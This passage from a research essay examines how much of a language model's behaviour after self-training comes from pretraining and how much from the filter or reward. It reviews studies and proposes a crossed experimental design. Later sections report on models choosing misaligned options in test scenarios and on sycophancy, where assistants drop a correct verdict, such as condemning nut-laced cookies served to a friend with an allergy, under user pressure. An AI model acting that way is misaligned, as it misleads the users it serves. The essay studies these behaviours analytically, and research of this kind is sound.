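These results strengthen the case for pretraining, since a cruder filter can carry less hidden information. They also make Wen and colleagues' comparison less impressive, because a base model that random labels can improve so much was not performing near its limit. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may have lowered its performance further. A space before a missing word is rare in Llama's input, so the model tended to predict a number there. On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the unaided model, while Wen and colleagues had reported 65%.

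A more serious problem is that true labels leaked into one of the tests. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that the consistency rule Wen and colleagues used for common misconceptions grouped answers by their true labels, though Wen and colleagues describe it as forbidding two different answers from both being true. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule required all four to get the same label, so a model that confidently labeled London false would automatically get the other three right. The 90.9% in the table is therefore not a fully unsupervised result, although nobody showed the model a label.

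Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and the original settings. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. A researcher would need an answer key to know when to stop at the peak.

The simple methods also come closer to training on correct labels when the training set is small. With about 2,000 examples, they did nearly as well. With about 30,000, correct labels added about ten percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large fine-tuning run teaches the model something new rather than just bringing out what it already had. If so, even when self-training matches a small labeled set, a larger set might still teach the model something new.

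### When another feature stands out more

A filter built from the base model can also pick up the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with political statements that were each true or false, and liberal or conservative. All the methods labeled the statements by political leaning when prompted to do so, but almost all still followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness when prompted for correctness.

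Canavan and colleagues also added irrelevant features to pairs of math solutions. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers think a method finds whatever feature is most salient to the model, and that agreement with a person is more salient than grammar.

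They tested feeding a model's labels back into its prompts, which takes less compute than ICM, but they didn't test ICM. The method failed on the political statements. It did better on news-site comments, where most methods labeled by toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

The prompt evidently doesn't fully control the labels, and when they follow a feature nobody asked for, pretraining deserves the credit. But then a test succeeds only if the behavior the researcher wants happens to match the feature that stands out. "Helpful and harmless" may have worked so well because those qualities stand out in the pairs of answers people tend to collect.

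### Training on everything or only on checked answers

If filtering by the model's own judgment helps, a run that keeps every sample should do worse. Two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on this. Zhang and colleagues had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and trained them on the results, removing only empty answers and one-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. Five other models gained 2.1 to 7.5 points.

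Zhang and colleagues kept every sample, but they changed the temperature and used truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before the model samples. Truncation is a filter that acts on tokens instead of whole answers, and the model's own probabilities determine which tokens it removes. Training on ordinary samples, without these changes, would on average leave the model unchanged.

The paper explains the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after a comparison sign, only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens could lead to good solutions. A high temperature helps the model try different approaches at forks but causes mistakes at locks. Training on truncated samples removes most of the unlikely tokens at locks, so the trained model can safely use a higher temperature. Adjusting the original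 model's temperature could not do this, and the best score it produced was 43.5%.

In the most extreme version, the team set the temperature to 2 and turned truncation off. About 62% of the samples contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%. This was the best score from a grid of checkpoints and temperatures, though nearby settings came within a point or two. A model can't learn much programming from gibberish, so the ability must have been there already. But it may not have come from pretraining, because all six models had gone through post-training.

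In Lee and Liang's experiments, by contrast, training on unfiltered solutions made Qwen3-4B worse at coding, while training on solutions that passed the model's own checks improved its scores by about four points on each of two benchmarks. The studies used different models and problems, and Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues argue that a low temperature also reduces useful variety at forks, which could explain the harm. Nobody has varied the sampling settings and the self-check together, so it is unclear how much checking would still help with better settings.

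Lee and Liang also had an untrained Qwen3-4B write up to eight solutions to each test problem, check them with the same judge instructions, and return one that passed. This raised its score on a 2026 mathematics competition from 59.3% to 68.0%, while training on checked solutions raised it to 69.3%. The untrained model needed up to 168 calls per problem, compared with one for the trained model. The original weights and the judge's instructions were therefore enough to produce 8.7 of the 10 points gained through training, and training mostly reduced the number of calls needed.

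The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained less, and its score on one science benchmark fell slightly. A weak model generates worse samples and is also worse at checking them. Stricter checks didn't always help, because they could leave too little to train on when there were only a few samples per question.

### Filtering by a model's own beliefs

Factual writing allows a direct comparison between a model's judgment and an outside source. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), three chat models wrote about people, stories and medical terms. A program split each text into single claims and removed those that failed a filter. One filter checked the claims against Wikipedia articles. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether the model treats a claim as true. A third removed claims at random.

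Before training, articles supported 29.6% of the claims in Mistral-7B-Instruct's biographies. After the model trained on its own text, the figure was 53.4% with the random filter, 69.5% with the Wikipedia filter and 76.6% with the probe. Training on Wikipedia text itself gave 54.9%. The probe gave the highest average for all three models in all three domains, although its lead in one case was only 0.1 points.

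The probe beat the Wikipedia filter even though the final evaluation used the same Wikipedia check. This is probably because training a model on correct but unfamiliar facts encourages it to make claims it has no basis for. The model has some basis for the claims that pass the probe, so training on them teaches it to stay within its knowledge.

The random filter alone produced half of the 47-point gain. The biographies shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 13, and the model declined to answer more than a quarter of the time. Shorter, more cautious answers contain fewer mistakes regardless of which claims the filter removes.

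The probe also relied partly on outside information, since it learned which activations go with true claims from Wikipedia-based labels for 250 other people. The study counts the probe's judgments as internal because those people appear in neither the training nor the test set. That rules out memorized facts about the test subjects, but the probe still learned what to look for from the labels. Other language models also split the texts into claims and rejoined the surviving ones, so the method was not strictly self-training.

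### Pretraining inside the reward model

A filter that looks external can still reflect much of a base model's pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, that the same developer trained on the same preference data. On a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models and 54 such prompts, the difference between communion words and agency words was medium-sized.

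The team found the same difference in the log-probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the purely pretrained ones. They also used the fact that the difference between two models can be written as a reward:

r(y) = log p_Llama(y) − log p_Gemma(y), up to a constant and a scale

The difference between a token's log probability under Llama and under Gemma is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. To keep very improbable tokens from dominating, the team weighted each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. When they compared the two instruction-tuned models this way, "Freedom" ranked first of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second to last, ahead only of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama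 and Gemma models that the team tried.

To test whether preference data would remove the difference, they trained reward models from both families with the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. These runs started from instruction-tuned models, so the evidence linking the gap to pretraining comes from the log-probabilities, not the retraining.

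Some of a reward model's behavior therefore comes from its own base model rather than its human annotators, but that base model may not be the one under test. If a Gemma reward model filters a Llama model's samples, a preference for communion comes from Gemma's pretraining, which is outside information for Llama. If both come from Llama, the samples and the scores share a tendency, and the filter strengthens it. A judge given a favorite animal also passed on its preference most easily in this setup. The study's evidence concerns one-word answers about values, so it is hard to say how much of a reward model's judgment about helpfulness comes from its base model.

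### What still comes from outside

The instructions to the judge are outside information even when the judge and the writer share all their weights. Wen and colleagues' base model judged helpfulness because someone asked it to. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's behavior across contexts, as a way to choose among solutions that fit the supervision. It makes a similar distinction for this whole family of methods between the search for coherence, which needs no labels, and the full training pipeline, which is "semi-supervised".

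Researchers also choose the tasks, and that choice can make one concept stand out. Canavan and colleagues trained some of their methods to recognize malicious commands in sequences of computer commands. When 99% or more of the training examples were safe, every method that learned from them distinguished safe from malicious commands poorly. Balancing a dataset in advance requires already knowing something about its labels.

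Some methods need one bit of information from an answer key. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. The method doesn't determine which end of that direction means "true", so Canavan and colleagues picked the end that agreed better with the known answers, and Wen and colleagues did the same when they used the method as a baseline. This is a reasonable way to measure what the activations contain, but in a self-training test it would be equivalent to telling the half-rude model which half to keep.

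Thresholds and stopping rules are easier to overlook. Lee and Liang trained their model without any correct solutions, but they chose among checkpoints using scores on validation problems with known answers. ICM was unstable when Shrivastava and colleagues ran it, and with a method that unstable, the choice of when to stop could determine whether the labels are 75% or 46% accurate. A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the number of steps beforehand and reporting the last checkpoint.

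### Self-trained verifiers that learned from answer keys

Some methods are trained less independently than their names suggest. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model often can't find the flaw in its own solution but can when it also sees a correct one. They show the correct solution to one copy of Qwen3-8B and train another copy to give the same feedback without seeing it. They call the verifier self-trained because the two copies start with the same weights.

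On the hardest science problems, the model scored 1.5% without a verifier. Using an untrained copy of itself as the verifier raised this to only 2.1%, while a verifier trained with reference solutions raised it to 21.0%. Wu and Raghunathan also describe a version of their generator training "not using oracle solutions", in which the model revises its answers using its own untrained feedback. That version still rewards final answers that match the known ones.

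Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, 2026) trained a model to judge whether its own solutions were correct. A program compared the solutions with known answers and rewarded the model when its verdict matched the result. Over 1,000 steps with 128 solutions each, the answer key supplied about 128,000 correctness labels. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%. It also became better at solving problems, although it was never rewarded for solving them.

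Both papers state where the labels come from. But a later self-training test could mislead if it used such a verifier as the model's "own" judgment. The filter would share the model's architecture and most of its training history, but some of the information in its weights would come from an answer key used in training.

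## Varying the base model and the filter together to divide the credit

Swapping filters shows how the choice of filter affects one base model, but another base model might respond quite differently to the same two filters. To find out, researchers need a crossed experiment, which pairs every base model with every filter. Only such an experiment could justify a claim that, say, 70% of a behavior came from pretraining. The best example so far suggests that there is no single such percentage.

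### Three starting points and three rewards

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Donovan Clay and colleagues varied how often a model produced a chosen target before reinforcement learning began. They left one copy of the model unchanged, fine-tuned a second on the target to make it more likely, and trained a third to minimize the target's probability, which fell to nearly zero. Each copy then went through reinforcement learning with either a sparse reward, given only for complete success, or a dense reward, which also gave partial credit. The scores before reinforcement learning serve as the no-reward condition.

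The raised copies learned the target from text that the researchers supplied. Fine-tuning therefore stands in for pretraining here, and the experiment shows the effect of a model's coverage, wherever it came from.

In one task, the target was a 68-character movie line about life and a box of chocolates. The sparse reward was 1 for an answer that contained the exact line, with up to half a point off for extra text. The dense reward was

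1 − D/n

where D is the number of single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two. An answer that leaves out the last word is four characters short. It earns 0.94 from the dense reward and nothing from the sparse one.

The table shows how often four Qwen models produced the line in 10,000 samples.

| Model | Raised, before | Raised, sparse reward | Untouched, before | Untouched, sparse reward | Untouched, dense reward |
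|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |

The suppressed copies never produced the line in these tests, either before or after training, and the dense reward did not help them.

With the sparse reward, the unmodified Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly, while Qwen3-1.7B got stuck at 10%. At the start, Qwen2-7B wrote the line about once in 28 samples and Qwen3-1.7B about once in 208, so the smaller model had far fewer successes to learn from. The models also differ in size and generation, but raising Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate to 14% was enough to get it to 98.7%. This is good evidence for the coverage principle, at least when the reward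 is sparse.

The other task was a problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The goal is to count the pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so even the untouched copy was not a base model. The table shows how often each copy gave the right answer.

| Starting model | No reward | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
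|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Untouched | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 128 samples, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Luck could partly explain why the untouched model improved from 5 correct answers to 13 with the sparse reward, and why it beat the raised model by 118 to 111 with the dense reward. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the untouched model's 10.2% with the sparse reward and 92.2% with the dense reward, but repeated runs would show how reliably the dense reward produces that gap.

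### What the dense reward contained

The expression in the problem factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so either 3x = −2y or 4x = 3y. There are 67 pairs of the first kind within the limits and 51 of the second. That makes 118, but both counts include the pair x = 0, y = 0, so the answer is 117.

For the dense reward, a judge with 32 billion parameters read each answer and looked for five parts of this solution:

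1. a valid algebraic approach, such as factoring (0.05)
2. the correct relations between x and y (0.05)
3. the correct use of the limits −100 and 100 (0.10)
4. the correct count for at least one of the two cases (0.15)
5. the subtraction of the pair counted twice (0.25)

An answer of 117 earned 1.0, while 118 earned 0.6 because the researchers knew which mistake would lead to it. The judge took off 0.3 for going in circles and 0.5 for leaving out the required box around the final number. Later steps earned more than earlier ones so that the model would not stop improving at partial credit.

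The sparse reward contained only the number 117. The dense reward described much of the solution, more like the marking scheme a teacher writes after solving the problem. People who already knew the solution therefore contributed a good deal to the jump to 92.2%. The model still had to write the steps itself, and Clay and colleagues report that some of its solutions differed from the one they had used to train the raised copy.

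In the paper's tests, a dense reward helped models that already succeeded between 0.3% and 4% of the time, but no model that started at zero ever produced the target. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behavior that had almost no support in the base model.

The suppressed model's zero on the AIME problem is also hard to interpret. With the dense reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6, which is what an answer of 118 earns and also the total for the five steps. The model may therefore have learned most of the solution while the earlier suppression still kept it from writing 117. If so, the zero reflects that suppression more than a lack of mathematical ability. Reading the model's answers would settle this.

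### Adding two causes in both orders

The raised model reached 85.9% with the sparse reward, while the untouched model scored 3.9% with no reward. We can divide the credit for this 82-point difference between the raised starting chance and the reward.

If we raise the starting chance first, the score rises by 22.7 points, to 26.6%, and adding the reward then raises it by another 59.3. If we add the reward first, it adds only 6.3 points, and raising the starting chance then adds 75.7. The final score is the same either way, but how much of the gain we credit to the starting chance depends on the order.

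The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, takes the average over all possible orders. In machine learning, *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses it to divide a statistical model's explanatory power among several features. The calculation adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the improvement that each one brings. For two causes A and B, the share of A is

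½ × [(score with A alone − score with neither) + (score with both − score with B alone)]

The raised starting chance therefore contributes ½ × (22.7 + 75.7), or about 49 points, and the sparse reward contributes ½ × (6.3 + 59.3), or about 33. Together they account for all 82 points.

Raising the starting chance alone adds 22.7 points and the sparse reward alone adds 6.3, or 29 in total. The other 53 points appear only when both are present. The Shapley value gives half of those points to each cause because it treats causes symmetrically. This is a fair way to divide credit, but it hides how much of the gain depends on having both, and nothing in the training runs shows that half is the right amount.

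### The share depends on the filter and the baseline

The same calculation gives very different results for other parts of the AIME table.

| Comparison | Reward | Starting chance earns | Reward earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised with untouched | Sparse | 49 points | 33 points |
| Raised with untouched | Dense | 9 points | 74 points |
| Untouched with suppressed | Sparse | 7 points | 3 points |
| Untouched with suppressed | Dense | 48 points | 44 points |

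The raised starting chance receives 60% of the credit with the sparse reward, but only 10% with the dense reward. The extra training on the target was the same in both cases, but it mattered less with the dense reward because that reward could bring the untouched model to 92.2% without it.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The last row of the table divides the credit for that 92.2% using the suppressed model as the baseline. The untouched model's starting chance was only 3.9%, but it now gets 48 points of the credit because the dense reward had no effect without it.

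The share also varies between models when the reward and the task stay the same. In the movie-line task with the sparse reward, the raised starting chance accounts for 13% of the credit for Qwen2-7B and 71% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen2-7B could learn the line from its own occasional successes, while Qwen3-8B had none.

For a question about pretraining, the obvious baseline is a model with no pretraining at all. Such a model would write gibberish, and no filter could find a polite answer in it. If the base model is polite with probability p₀ before filtering and p₁ afterward, pretraining then earns

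(p₀ + p₁)/2

and the filter earns (p₁ − p₀)/2. For a base model that goes from 2% to 99% polite, that is 50.5 points for pretraining and 48.5 for the filter. But under this baseline pretraining always earns at least half of the final score. An experiment can't provide evidence for a result that the choice of baseline guarantees.

Another reasonable baseline for the same training run is a model that is equally likely to be polite or rude. Under the odds rule, multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so in this idealized case the two contributions add up with no joint part to divide. The base model's 2% is 3.9 units below even odds on the log scale. Three rounds of a filter that is 18 times as likely to keep a polite answer as a rude one add 8.7 units, for a final value of 4.8, or about 99%. Measured from this baseline, pretraining made the model less polite, and the filter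 accounts for more than the entire final value.

The problem remains when researchers vary the pretraining itself instead of imitating it with fine-tuning. When Mao and colleagues rewarded correct arithmetic, the average score of an early OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, while that of the checkpoint from the end of pretraining rose from 2.5% to 82%. The Shapley value assigns about 42 points to the additional pretraining and 40 to the rewards. The split is nearly even mostly because each added almost nothing without the other.

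### Questions that still have an answer

Some narrower questions about credit can be answered definitely by comparing specific runs, without a rule for dividing the credit. In the AIME experiment, the sparse reward added 59 points to the model with the raised starting chance, and raising the starting chance added 76 points to the result of training with the sparse reward.

A crossed experiment can also show whether the filter's effect depends on the base model. The sparse reward multiplied the untouched model's odds of success by 2.8 and the raised model's by 17. Under the odds rule, the two factors would be equal, so the dependence isn't just a result of measuring in percentage points. It fits the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens rare behavior slowly.

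Researchers can also ask whether a particular ingredient was necessary. The extra training on the target was necessary for a high AIME score with the sparse reward but not with the dense one. Such a result holds only for the filters tested, and a better reward might still raise the suppressed model's score.

These comparisons can't show what percentage of the credit belongs to the base model in general. Training on kept samples multiplies the model's probabilities by the filter's rewards. We can say how a product changes when one factor changes, but we can't divide the credit for it between the factors without first choosing a baseline and a scale.

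### The runs a sound test needs

For a test of whether a base model already contains a polite assistant, a researcher would need at least five kinds of training run:

- Unfiltered samples. The model trains on everything it wrote. Comparing this run with the untrained model shows the effect of the prompts, the sampling settings and the training itself.
- Random selection. A random draw keeps as many samples as the intended filter does. Any consistent difference from the unfiltered run comes from the size of the training set, so this run is the fairest baseline for the remaining three.
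- A filter from the base model. The base model judges its own samples. The gain over random selection shows what the model's judgment adds, together with the instructions that tell it what to look for.
- The opposite filter. It uses the intended filter's scores in reverse and keeps the same number of samples. The distance between the results of the two filters shows how far the choice of filter can move the behavior.
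- The intended filter. Its lead over the filter from the base model shows what the outside judge contributes beyond the model's own judgment.

The researcher would repeat all five with at least one other base model. Ideally, the two models would differ only in their pretraining text, because models from different companies also differ in architecture, size and other ways. Models with the same starting score can still improve by very different amounts. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems, but after training with the same correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

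When each filter is built from its own base model, changing the base model also changes the filter. To separate these effects, each model should also judge the other's samples. Training the filters on many human preferences doesn't replace this step, because differences inherited from the base models can persist. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a striking gap remained between reward models built on Gemma and on Llama even after training on more than 630,000 preferences, though the training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

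The prompts, including any instructions, principles and seed demonstrations, have to stay the same in every run, since a sentence or two of instructions can change the outcome of training even with random rewards. The number of training steps, the number of settings tried and the stopping rule also have to stay the same. The evaluator should be unrelated to the model that filtered the samples, because judges can favor students of models related to them.

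The table below shows three possible patterns for two base models, A and B. The figures are invented and give the share of polite answers after training.

| Run | Pretraining decides (A, B) | Filter decides (A, B) | Both needed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered or random selection | 70%, 5% | 30%, 20% | 20%, 0% |
| Filter from the base model | 90%, 5% | 35%, 25% | 60%, 0% |
| Opposite filter | 60%, 3% | 2%, 1% | 1%, 0% |
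| Intended filter | 95%, 10% | 97%, 96% | 95%, 0% |

The pattern on the left would support crediting pretraining, because model A is mostly polite and model B mostly rude whichever filter the researcher uses. In the middle pattern, the filter determines whether each model ends up polite or rude. Pretraining still made both kinds of answer available, but it did so in both models. In the pattern on the right, the intended filter works only on model A. The researcher can then report that A's pretraining and this filter were both necessary, but should not try to turn that into percentages.

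A training method that barely changes the model, like Chaudhry's fine-tuning on puzzle solutions, would also produce the left-hand pattern. A researcher who credits pretraining because the opposite filter failed should therefore show that the same method can reverse some other habit in the same model.

Starting rates near zero cause a different problem. If a base model is polite 2% of the time, the opposite filter can lower that rate by at most 2 percentage points, while the intended filter can raise it by up to 98. The intended filter would look far more powerful even if both filters changed the odds by the same factor. Reporting odds as well as percentages avoids this, as does choosing prompts on which the base model is polite about half the time.

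Repeating five kinds of run eight times on each of two base models takes 80 training runs, and eight repetitions were too few for some of the random-reward experiments. Results from earlier runs can replace only a little of this work. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested whether the improvements in one trained version of a base model could predict which problems a separate training run would improve on. The correlation was 0.37 for one base model and 0.28 for another. This was better than the best prediction from the base model alone (0.28 and 0.16), but too weak to show what an untested filter would have done.

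### Experiments on assistant behavior

A limited search found no published study that ran this whole design on assistant behavior. Several studies ran parts of it, mostly with training text that other models or people wrote.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) comes closest to a simple crossed design. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, three times per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently. They checked whether the trained models resembled each other more when they shared a pretrained model or when they shared a dataset. On a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014.

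Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. The comparison favors that conclusion, but even 0.104 indicates weak grouping, and the two models also have different architectures. Some of the biases hardly existed before fine-tuning. On the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions, for example, OLMo went from 0.04 before its original instruction tuning to −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the datasets were swapped, most versions of each model kept the same direction of bias. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a tendency whose direction depended on the pretrained model, so "mainly from pretraining" is somewhat oversimplified.

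Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used a similar design and found that the dataset mattered a great deal. They trained four Llama and Qwen base models on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a synthetic dataset made with the Self-Instruct method. On questions about immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised its share of neutral answers by 1 point and of supportive answers by 15. The other models changed in broadly the same way.

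These two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Instruction datasets contain many answers that take a position or decline to, so a model can copy the stance directly. They are less likely to contain consistent examples of a subtle reasoning error, so the pretrained model's tendencies can have more influence there. Pretraining and later training may therefore contribute in different proportions to an assistant's opinions and to its habits of thought. Bhatia and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two stages to future work.

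*Alignment Pretraining* varied the base model while keeping the later training the same. It tested the models on scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text lowered this to 9%, and adding stories about misbehaving ones raised it to 51%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model pretrained with stories about well-behaved systems still chose it 9% of the time.

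The model with bad examples started out worse than the ordinary one but ended up better. The paper suggests that bad behavior may be easier to train away when a model has seen more of it. Whatever the reason, a base model's starting rate does not reliably predict how it will respond to training. A self-training test with only one base model could easily miss this.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, varied both pretraining and fine-tuning. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents, so that the model would learn the voice of a principled assistant from the start. Then they fine-tuned models pretrained with and without the reflections, either on conversations in the same voice or on ordinary answers to the same prompts. They measured how much more the matching conversations helped the model that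 had seen the reflections than the one that had not.

The extra benefit was large for choices in moral dilemmas about AI, where the values from pretraining emerged only after matching fine-tuning. It was much smaller for resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Raising the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data made models more resistant to jailbreaks but had little effect on the dilemmas. The relative contributions of pretraining and later training therefore differed between the two behaviors within a single experiment. An outside model wrote both the reflections and the matching conversations, so Minder and colleagues tested the effect of agreement between two sets of supplied text, not the selection of a model's own samples.

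The closest study to a filter swap on an assistant's manners is Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), where sycophancy means giving in to a user who offers no new evidence. For each of 240 short moral accounts, they attributed a verdict to the model, had the user object, and measured how far the objection moved the model compared with a neutral remark. They then tested whether the questions on which a base model gave in predicted those on which its trained versions did. A score of 0 means the base model's pattern adds nothing to what its answers without pressure already predict, and 1 means perfect prediction.

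Five versions of OLMo-3 7B were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning on demonstrations. The base model's pattern scored 0.94 for the version trained on mathematics and 0.91 for the one trained on code, but only 0.33 for the one trained to follow instructions. It scored 0.09 or less for the two released assistants, which had been fine-tuned on demonstrations.

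The study can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the questions, because each version had its own prompts as well as its own reward. Pretraining appears to deserve most of the credit after training on mathematics and little after training on instructions, but the score of 0.94 may only mean that rewards for mathematics barely changed the model's answers to moral questions. The scores were also lower, from 0.05 to 0.76, when the exchange appeared in the chat models' format.

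Huang and Cai also show why an evaluator should compare individual answers as well as averages. In one of their accounts, the writer describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Two assistants built on the same Llama 3.1 base model judged this account, and the user disagreed with their verdict. The probability of abandoning the verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant. Two filters could likewise produce assistants that give in equally often on average but on different questions. A single politeness or sycophancy score would then make the choice of filter look unimportant.
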